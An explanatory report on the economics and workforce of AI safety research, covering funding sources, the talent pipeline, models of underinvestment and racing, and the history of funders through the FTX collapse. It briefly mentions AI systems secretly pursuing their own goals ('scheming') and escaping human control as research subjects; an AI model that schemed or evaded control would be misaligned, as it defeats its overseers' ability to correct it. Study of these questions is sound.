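# Why AI safety research has had few investors and senior researchers, and how its funding and workforce have grown

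## What AI safety research is, who pays for it and how people enter it

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical researchers study how AI systems behave and look for ways to make them reliable. Others work on policy, law and institutions, which people in the field mostly call governance. By the usual account, a handful of philanthropists have paid for this work and people early in their careers have done much of it. Whether that account is right depends a good deal on what counts as safety research and who counts as an investor or a senior researcher.

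### What counts as safety research

Researchers disagree about how broad the field of AI safety is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many people in the field would probably agree with it if asked, but in practice tend to reserve the term for catastrophic harms, often from systems that do not exist yet, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this a mistake, partly because the boundary of a discipline affects whom politicians and the public treat as experts.

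Their argument is about what the term ought to mean, but people who compile figures often use it in the narrow sense. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, estimates the technical workforce by counting only people who work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A count based on the Safety Conception would be far larger.

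Most technical safety research is empirical, which means researchers run experiments on existing models. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for newcomers, gives its author's own estimate that more than 80 per cent of full-time researchers do this kind of work. The rest is theoretical, and much of it involves proving theorems about how future systems might behave.

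One example of safety research is debate, a proposed method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors do. An AI system answers a question, a second system (often a copy of the first) challenges the answer, and the first defends it. A supervisor who can't check the answer may still be able to tell which side argued better, and can use that verdict to train the system. Safety research also includes work on governance. In the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford said he thought too few people worked on how countries that agreed to limit AI development could verify that the others were complying.

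Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems able to do more, for example by training a larger model that performs better on all kinds of tasks. In practice the boundary is hard to draw, because a more capable model often does better on safety tests too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggested that researchers who claim a safety improvement should also measure how their method affects general ability, for instance accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. If safety improves and general ability hardly changes, the method has improved safety relative to capability.

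*Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capabilities, so a developer could advertise a bigger model as progress on safety. It was hard to predict which benchmarks had this flaw, and the paper recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability.

Techniques also move between safety research and the rest of machine learning over time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one author's database of events in the field, records that this technique began as a safety topic and became standard practice across machine learning. Someone who works on it now may therefore not be a safety researcher, although anyone who did so in 2017 plainly was.

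Ordinary product safety means making a system behave acceptably for its customers. For example, an engineer might reduce the number of harmful answers a released chatbot gives and check that the change has not made it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a report on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, describes such implementation work as a separate job from safety research at the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). The implementation jobs require skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and the labs fill them largely with their existing engineers. A headcount that includes these jobs will therefore probably show a more experienced workforce.

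### Four sources of money

Money for safety research comes from philanthropic grants, equity investment, government budgets and companies' own spending. These funders differ most in what they expect in return.

A funder pays for research, usually by grant, in the hope of progress on a problem rather than a financial return. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out the reasoning of the largest philanthropic funder in the field, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The organisation treats the amount it gives away as a rough proxy for the useful opportunities it has found, and expects to keep rejecting proposals it considers good so that it can favour its most important bets.

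Other funders have different ideas of progress. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists some that concentrate on academic research or the misuse of AI, and others that give small sums to individuals or fill urgent gaps. Some funders take applications, while others mostly seek out projects themselves. A few practise regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them award grants from it as they see fit.

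An investor provides money in exchange for a share of a company. Venture capital, the form most relevant to young companies, goes to businesses that look likely to grow. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes first seed money to test an idea and build a prototype, then early rounds to develop the product and win customers, and finally larger rounds to expand. The investor gets cash back only at the exit, when the company sells shares to the public or another firm buys it, though the investment can also end in bankruptcy. A safety research group can take venture capital only if it is a company with some prospect of selling something. *A genealogy of AI safety* names start-ups that work on AI security, on testing models, and on interpretability, the study of how a model internally arrives at its outputs.

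Governments pay for AI safety research by running their own institutes, giving research grants and buying advice. The United Kingdom runs the AI Security Institute, whose staff assess the risks of advanced systems and inform policymakers. *Support us*, a page by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, lists paid consultations for the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Governments mostly want knowledge they can use in policy or, under a contract, a specified piece of work.

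Companies that build AI systems employ safety teams, and they want methods that work on their own models and keep the product worth buying. 80,000 Hours says a practical safety technique has to keep a system competitive with less safe ones. Companies also pay outside organizations for work. For example, Epoch AI has evaluated models for xAI and built a small pilot benchmark for Anthropic.

Some funders fit more than one category. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that makes both donations and for-profit investments, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and has begun funding work on AI risks. Payments have to be classified by what the funder expects in return, because the funder's legal form can be misleading.

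### From a first course to leading research

People in AI safety research use the term "talent pipeline" for the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs that leads into the field. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives the usual order for technical research. A newcomer starts with an introductory course that takes about a week, surveys the field and is easy to get into, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot.

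A technical bootcamp comes next. The best-known one lasts a month and uses programming exercises to teach the fundamentals of neural networks and the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. People at this stage tend to be either physicists, mathematicians and other scientists who know how to do research but have written little code, or software developers who can code but learn to do research later, under a mentor.

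Newcomers find a mentor through a fellowship, a paid, time-limited placement in which they do research under supervision. Most fellowships last about three months, with several fellows working as a team under one senior scientist. Many people first do an unpaid, part-time version online, sometimes more than once, while keeping their jobs. The research a fellow writes up counts for more than having held the fellowship, and a paper at a leading machine-learning conference counts for more than a preprint or a forum post. Researchers who already have several machine-learning publications can skip most of this and apply for jobs directly. For everyone else, the *Roadmap* estimates that the process takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median case.

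People entering the field are likely to start as contributors, who carry out research. A research lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction. Moving from contributor to lead can take far longer than the earlier stages. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of leads have a doctorate, though some contributors become leads without one. It says a doctorate, which takes four to six years, is useful mainly as practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. A field can open new bootcamps within a year, but to add leads that quickly it would have to attract them from elsewhere, because training them takes longer.

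Governance has fellowships too, but the people MATS Research interviewed put more weight on direct experience of government, because reading does not teach people how agencies and legislatures work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, points out that some government posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree.

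Some people who start on the path don't finish it. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists suspected "leaks", including applicants who give up after a rejection and fellows who go from one fellowship to the next without taking a job. Other researchers never followed the path. On the panel of *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Trager recalled that he was a professor of political science when a friend talked him into visiting Oxford. Gillian Hadfield called her own entry "reverse nepotism", because her son, then a graduate student, drew her in after she had worked for many years on the law and economics of institutions.

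### Seniority and age

Hadfield was an experienced scholar but new to AI safety. In terms of the field's capacity, a senior researcher is someone of any age who can set a research direction and supervise others. This includes a thirty-year-old who runs a team, but not yet a fifty-year-old lawyer who has just finished an introductory course.

Many people are in the lawyer's position. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to move into the field, who had an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy, operations and other work. If AI safety organisations hired all of them, the average age of the workforce would rise, but the number of people able to supervise a technical experiment might not change. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes mid-career entrants as lacking context on AI safety, and young entrants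 as lacking the skills and experience that the older ones have.

Different people can also do the two parts of a senior researcher's job, setting a research agenda and supervising others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, so an experienced manager from another industry might take over part of the supervision.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

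The usual account of the field contains three separate claims: few investors have funded AI safety research in exchange for a share of a company, the field has few senior researchers, and its workforce is young. None of these implies the others. Philanthropists could generously fund a field that investors ignore, and a young workforce could still have enough supervisors.

Philanthropic funding has grown sharply since 2024. Coefficient Giving alone more than doubled its yearly commitments to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expected another steep rise in 2026. Each of the three claims needs a date, because a description that was accurate in 2023 may be wrong now.

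There are several kinds of evidence. Economic theory can give reasons why investors or established scientists would hold back from AI safety research, but it cannot show how many did.

Grant records show commitments, the amounts funders have promised to each recipient. These are easily confused with disbursements, the amounts actually paid out, sometimes over several years. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that its own table can also count a dollar twice if one funder passes it to another, which then grants it to a researcher. Investment data are incomplete too. The OECD notes that some companies never disclose their funding rounds and that its data provider often adds smaller deals later, so figures for the latest year are provisional.

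Counts of people in AI safety depend on how compilers define the field and whether they count heads or full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two half-time workers count as one. Trends in these counts can also reflect how much effort went into compiling them. *A genealogy of AI safety* notes that its recorded events increase after 2023 partly because its data collection was more detailed for recent years. Surveys are the most direct way to learn researchers' ages and opinions, at least for those who answer.

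Interviews are better at explaining how a shortage arises than at measuring it. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. *New talent is coming to AI safety* found most of its career-changers among people who responded to an earlier article by the same team, which probably favoured people with a story to tell. Programme records follow participants from application to later employment, but the programmes often compile these records themselves. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cautions that a prestigious fellowship may place its alumni in jobs more successfully than most others do.

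## Theory: why investors and established researchers would hold back

Standard economic theory predicts that profit-seeking investors would neglect much of AI safety research, because most of the people who would gain from it would not be paying for it. Established scientists would stay away for more varied reasons, ranging from pay to how university departments received the subject. Both sets of reasons can be used to predict where money and people should turn up.

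### Why safety findings are hard to sell

An investor who backs research needs somebody to buy the result. Suppose a start-up discovers an early warning sign of deceptive behaviour in language models. An AI developer will want to know what the sign is before paying for it, but once it knows, it can look for the sign without the start-up. The start-up could patent its method, but rivals can often get the same result another way. It could also keep the method secret, but customers and regulators have little reason to trust a safety test that nobody outside the company has examined.

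A finding of this kind also isn't used up, so ten developers can use it as well as one can. Economists define a public good as something that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each beneficiary would rather let somebody else pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Exploratory research typically has large spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it, and most of its costs are fixed and come before any result. The paper expresses a strong suspicion that too little of this research is done, but offers no measurement. It also leaves open how much of the safety research society needs is exploratory, and how much consists of small improvements that a company might fund to improve its own products.

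Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when other people bear most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, compares many potential harms from AI with pollution, whose costs fall largely on society rather than the polluter. Economists call such costs externalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when a harm is spread over many people, appears late or is difficult to trace. It gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, so preventing the abuse mostly benefits the victim and saves the developer little.

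Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. If a company publishes a safety method, its rivals benefit without the expense, and if it slows its work to be careful, they may overtake it. According to the 2025 report, this pressure is strongest in markets with high fixed costs, low costs for each additional customer and network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. AI development has at least the first two features, since training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. A developer that releases its product a few months late may therefore lose customers to a rival. The report acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether companies underinvest in safety because the costs are immediate and the benefits uncertain.

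Suppose, for example, that a research project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, ten times the cost. If an AI company would bear 5 per cent of the loss from an accident, its own expected gain is $50 million, half the project's cost, so it declines to fund the project.

Five such companies would gain $250 million in total, so if each paid $20 million, each would come out $30 million ahead. But each would do better if it paid nothing and the other four paid $25 million each. Unless they can sign an agreement that binds all five, the project may never start. Even with an agreement, they would count only their own quarter of the benefit, because the other $750 million goes to people outside the negotiation. They would therefore still turn down a project with the same benefit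 that cost $300 million.

An outside investor faces the same problem. A start-up that did the research could charge each of the five companies $30 million and make a profit of $50 million, but only if it could stop companies that hadn't paid from using the result. A philanthropist who cares about the whole $1 billion would fund the project even if every developer in the world used the result for free.

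If the argument is right, we should expect investors to put their money mainly into products and services that a company can withhold from non-payers, and philanthropists and governments to pay for most of the findings that anyone can read. We should also expect companies to study the faults of their own products more readily than dangers to the wider world. A shortage of investors alone would be weaker evidence, because investors also avoid businesses with few customers, and some may not believe in the risk. The argument would be weakened if many investors funded open research with nothing to sell.

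### What a whole society would spend

The invented example assumes the size of the benefit. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, tries to estimate it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), using the methods governments use to value road safety or clean air. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If the risk of human extinction from AI is at least that large, a comparable effort might be worth making.

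In the model, a single representative person stands for the whole of society and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending during the period makes it less likely. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar spent on reducing risk does as much good as a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing risk, this condition becomes

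*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first uses deliberately low numbers, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. He values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in American government and about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Even with these low numbers, the rough calculation suggests spending 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, of income.

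The full model's baseline case assumes that the risk is 1 per cent if nobody does anything, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9 per cent if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk. If one future generation is given some weight instead, the share rises to 29.5 per cent.

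Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations. He let the risk vary from zero to 2 per cent, for instance, and the removable part from none to all of it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. But in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

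The 8 per cent average has received more attention than it deserves, because it depends on ranges that Jones chose and could not estimate from data. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold), a reader asked what the model assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The reader worried that spending $100 billion a year might make things worse, since people in the field already accuse one another of having increased the danger. Jones does include a measure of effectiveness and varies it widely, but in his formula more money can never raise the risk. If badly chosen projects can do harm, the best amount could be much lower than he estimates, particularly if the money has to be spent quickly.

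The model also has only one decision-maker, who bears the entire loss. It therefore offers a standard for what a society should do, not a prediction of what companies will do. Jones notes that the actions of AI labs have huge externalities, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used in AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on reducing the risk brings society about $3 of expected benefit in the baseline case. By the same formula, a company that bears 5 per cent of the loss would get 15 cents back. Any decision-maker who counted less than a third of the loss would spend nothing, even if they agreed with all of Jones's assumptions.

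If externalities matter, companies should spend much less on reducing the risk than the same beliefs about the danger would justify for a government. Low total spending isn't enough to test this, because it might only mean that people think the danger is tiny. A better test is how much companies spend when their leaders take the danger seriously. Jones lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among those who have publicly described AI as potentially catastrophic.

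### A race in which caution costs speed

Jones's model has no rivals, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team gets a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its system works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

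Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its precautions slightly. Its chance of winning goes up by the size of the cut divided by the maximum skill. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the level of precaution times the enmity, because the team cares about the difference only if the system works. On the other side, the cut makes a disaster more likely in the races that the team would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* if there are *n* teams. When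 gain and loss balance,

precaution = maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

with an upper limit of 1. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 1. Each chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster. With five teams the level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile to each other, they take full precautions and the chance is zero.

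The teams become less safe as they learn more about their own and one another's skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 2, there is no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. The formulas give a risk of 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's skill, because a leader who then sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

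More competitors usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal compared with precautions. The less skilled teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With a maximum skill of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

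A reader objected in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for the systems to work in the real world at all. This is a fair criticism of the assumption that every precaution slows a team down, since a team whose system failed every day would not win anything. The assumption is easier to defend for rare, severe failures, because a system can sell well for years before one occurs.

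The model applies most directly to the AI companies' own conduct. It explains why a company might shorten its tests, but not why an outside investor would refuse to back a safety start-up. Even the most ruthless team in the race would want a technique that made systems safer without slowing anyone down. If racing is an important cause of underinvestment, companies can be expected to resist safety measures that delay a release, accept ones that don't, and take less care over safety when a rival is close than when they have a comfortable lead.

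### Safety work that pays

Companies do spend money on safety, and the most straightforward reason is customer demand. A bank that uses an AI model to answer its clients will pay to prevent the model from leaking their data, because the bank would notice the leak and suffer from it. The same is true of a hospital that needs accurate summaries of its patients' records. Start-ups can therefore sell products such as protection against attacks, tests before a release and software that monitors a model in use.

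*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The risks include toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. Competition generally leads the firms that build the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider of the language model may invest too little, since part of the benefit goes to others who don't fully compensate it. These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues' race model mainly because safety can help a firm compete here, rather than only slowing it down.

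Because companies care about their reputation, the argument also applies to some harms that fall on outsiders. A company may lose customers and employees if its chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, even though he never paid for it. But this works only if people can connect the harm with the company, and if the harm happens soon enough to matter to the present managers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. This fits a concern for reputation, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long run.

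Legal liability goes further, because it can make a company pay for harm to people who were never its customers. In the invented example above, a company liable for the entire $1 trillion would gain $1 billion from the research, so it would be willing to spend $100 million on it. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, it can pay for at most 5 per cent of the damage, and its owners have no financial reason to care about the rest. Victims also have to prove what caused the harm, and in the worst cases there may be no working court to hear them. Liability therefore works best for harms that are common, moderate in size and easy to trace.

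*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compulsory insurance as a way around some of these obstacles. The insurer could be a mutual owned by the AI companies or an association of several insurers. A law that required companies to take part would also force them, or their insurers, into a joint venture on safety research, so none could leave the others to pay for it. The paper calls this an unconventional response and still considers public grants essential.

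These replies cover security, reliability, monitoring and the prevention of embarrassing or unlawful output. They apply much less to research on how future systems might escape human control, theoretical work that may not lead to a product, or ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. If the replies are right, spending on safety should rise after a new liability law or a public scandal, especially for the type of harm that the law or scandal involved. A lasting rise in companies' spending on open theoretical research would be harder to explain this way.

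### What an established researcher would give up

Some researchers face a calculation similar to an investor's. Someone with a successful career in machine learning already has a good salary, a reputation and perhaps a group of students. Moving into safety research puts part of this at risk, while a student who makes the same move has much less to lose.

Pay is the most obvious reason. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. This comparison leaves out professors and nonprofit researchers, as well as the shares that company employees often receive on top of their salary. But it does show why the same job offer can look very different to a student and to an engineer at a company. With invented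 figures, a $200,000 job at a nonprofit would mean a pay cut of $500,000 a year for an engineer earning $700,000, but would more than quadruple the income of a doctoral student on $45,000.

AI companies employ safety researchers too, so if lower pay deters experienced people, it should keep them out of universities and nonprofits more than out of the companies' safety teams. Nonprofits that raised their salaries should also find it easier to hire them. If the companies' safety teams had just as much trouble finding research leads, pay would be a poor explanation for the shortage.

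Companies also have computing power and access to their own models. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to study the most advanced models. They may be partly mistaken, because access varies within companies and some employees have little more than academics do.

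Existing skills also hold people back. A professor who has spent twenty years on computer vision has methods, grants and doctoral students that depend on the subject, and in a new field she might be hardly better than a bright beginner. Some people also underestimate what they could contribute. On the panel of *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Robert Trager recalled that when a colleague first tried to recruit him after 2016, he accepted that the subject was important but thought other people knew more and were better placed to work on it. He changed his mind in 2019, when he talked to people in the field and disagreed with much of what they told him about politics. Krueger said on the same panel that people used to believe only a mathematical genius could contribute, which he always thought was wrong.

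If established researchers stay out because they lack the skills, those who do enter should come from neighbouring subjects and keep using their old methods. Gillian Hadfield, for example, came from law and economics, and her first paper in the field applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. One would also expect more machine-learning professors to enter once safety research became mostly experiments on language models, which they already knew how to run.

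Academic incentives could also deter established researchers. Hiring and promotion committees usually look at grants and at publications in recognised journals and conferences. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the growth of the field, describes AI safety as having had "poor academic legibility" until recently, meaning that academics could not easily recognise or judge the work. Grants were also hard to get. Transformer reports that federal agencies in the United States have little interest in research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most organisations in the field turn to private donors.

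This argument suggests that tenured professors should enter the field sooner than untenured colleagues, because a permanent post protects them from most of the career risk. It also suggests that university departments should become more interested once the leading conferences accept safety papers and public agencies fund the work. It can't easily explain why people with permanent posts and plenty of grant money would stay out.

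### Hostility, and a field that kept to itself

For a long time, many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was a foolish subject. Krueger started graduate school in 2013, a year after an online course by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had persuaded him that powerful AI would probably arrive in his lifetime. He told the panel of *Current Issues in AI Safety* that he had hoped experts would give him good reasons not to worry. Instead, they told him that they had never thought about it, that it seemed silly and that they weren't going to think about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligent machines brought the subject to their attention, but Krueger remembers them as very hostile to it.

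Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, another member of the panel, said that AI safety and machine learning were very separate communities in those years. She helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised conferences to get the two communities talking.

Both think attitudes have changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and other academics agree. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the earlier attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to convert them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, according to Transformer. If hostility was the main obstacle, established researchers should have started to arrive in larger numbers from about 2023. A continuing shortage could mean that hostility was never the main reason, but it could also be a delayed effect, since a student put off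 by the mood of 2014 might otherwise have been a research lead by now.

Academics distrusted the field partly because of how its researchers worked. Much early research appeared as posts on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, rather than in journals or at conferences. A post can get a detailed reply within a day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take around three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." In 2023, Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

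The rest of machine learning has largely moved away from journals too. Researchers post their papers online before any review, and many have read the important ones before the conference. AI safety differed in that some of its work never reached a conference, so a professor who wanted to judge it had to read an unfamiliar forum that also hosted posts on transhumanism. Krueger wrote that some claims there led established researchers to conclude that the writers were very confident and knew very little.

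Critics also object to particular methods. In 2025 researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about fifty years earlier to teach language to apes. They argued that people who already believe in a danger tend to read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers on scheming. Specialists in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream research.

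Many AI safety researchers, employers and funders know one another socially, live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group, said it was much easier to take on somebody he knew than to vet a stranger. This gives insiders an advantage over experienced scientists from elsewhere, who are usually strangers to the recruiter. Transformer, a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also has links to effective altruism, warns that this insularity may become a liability unless the field engages with outsiders and earns their trust.

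Hostility and insularity probably made each other worse, though it is hard to say which came first. Researchers who expected mockery at conferences had good reason to write for their friends, and academics who then saw only forum posts had reason to think the field wasn't serious. If insularity itself deters senior people, organisations that publish in peer-reviewed venues and recruit openly should attract more of them than equally well-funded ones that don't. Professors who decline to join should also cite doubts about the evidence, not just pay or prestige.

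### Why students started the field

Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, published a well-known essay in 1993 on the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Wei Dai asked why nobody with established credentials founded a field at the time to deal with the risks, and why the task "fell to a bunch of kids/students". Dai himself had released a free library of encryption software in 1995, and he says AI risk was part of his motivation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He turned to safety around 2000. Bostrom was a doctoral student when he became interested, and founded his institute at Oxford in 2005.

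Ngo was not surprised. He replied that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older people are more shaped by existing ideas and have much more to lose, which outweighs their expertise and resources. Dai answered that he could think only of counterexamples: cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory. He thought much more established researchers had founded all of these, but acknowledged that the fields were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety.

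His examples are less clear than that. Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his famous paper on computation, but Alonzo Church, who reached a similar result at about the same time, was already teaching at Princeton. Martin Hellman was a professor at Stanford when he helped invent public-key cryptography, while Ralph Merkle, who had the idea independently, was a student. Another participant pointed out that Gregory Chaitin was quite young when he helped invent algorithmic information theory. So several of these fields had young and established founders at the same time. AI safety may be unusual in how few established people joined the young ones in its first years.

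Dai's own history suggests one reason for this. He began to worry about an AI takeover in 1994, when he read a Vinge novel as a first-year student, but he went into cryptography because he thought plenty of smarter people would be working on AI safety. More than twenty years later, Trager, by then a professor, stayed out at first for much the same reason. The problem is the same as that of the five companies, but with careers instead of money, because each person agrees that somebody should do the work and expects somebody else to do it.

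Ngo's explanation and Dai's experience lead to different predictions. If older researchers stay out because new fields threaten their ideas and standing, they should be sceptical of the risk when asked about it, and more of them should join as the field becomes respectable. If they stay out because they assume others are already dealing with the problem, many of them should say that it is important but that they have never considered working on it. Personal persuasion would then make a large difference, as it did for Trager, whom a friend eventually persuaded.

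## Grant records: how philanthropic funding grew

At first, wealthy individuals usually paid the students and outsiders who started the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied for years on gifts from people in the technology industry, including the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Institutions began giving later, and for a long time they gave very little by today's standards.

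### From private gifts to grant programmes

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The institute held an open competition and that summer awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, many of them at universities. Professors could now apply for AI safety money much as they would for any other research grant.

Open Philanthropy contributed to the competition and entered the field in the same year. It had grown out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the field was so small that the organisation mainly funded training and new research centres. It also lacked people to fund and a clear strategy.

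Tallinn started the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019. People who needed less money could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations started in 2017. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's median. Grants of that size suited people who wanted a few months to learn how to do research.

Estimates for these years are rough. One is about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, another is about $40 million for spending by funders linked to effective altruism in 2019, and a third is $10 million to $50 million for 2020. A single gift could also exceed all other funding. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, which would make 2021 the field's best-funded year by far if the gift counted as research funding. But the institute is an intermediary, so its receiving the money did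 not mean that researchers had received it. The grants it lists for 2025 total $7.08 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

### The FTX Future Fund

The next large funder, the FTX Future Fund, also got its money from cryptocurrency, through Sam Bankman-Fried and his exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and by August had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects. That made it the second-largest funder within months, behind Open Philanthropy, which granted about $73 million in all of 2022. The Future Fund gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to a Cornell University mathematician for work on alignment theory.

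FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had not received the money they were promised. Others, who had been paid after about 11 August, might have to return the money to the bankrupt company, even if they had already spent it on salaries. Researchers who had never dealt with FTX now had to compete with these grantees for other funders' money. The $32 million may be too high, since it isn't clear how many of these grants the fund ever paid in full.

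Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell to about $46 million in 2023, while SFF's rose from about $7 million to about $30 million. Neither change necessarily shows a trend. Open Philanthropy's annual totals vary widely because it often committed several years' money at once, such as $11 million over five years to a centre at Berkeley in 2021. Still, anyone who lost an FTX grant had few other funders to turn to.

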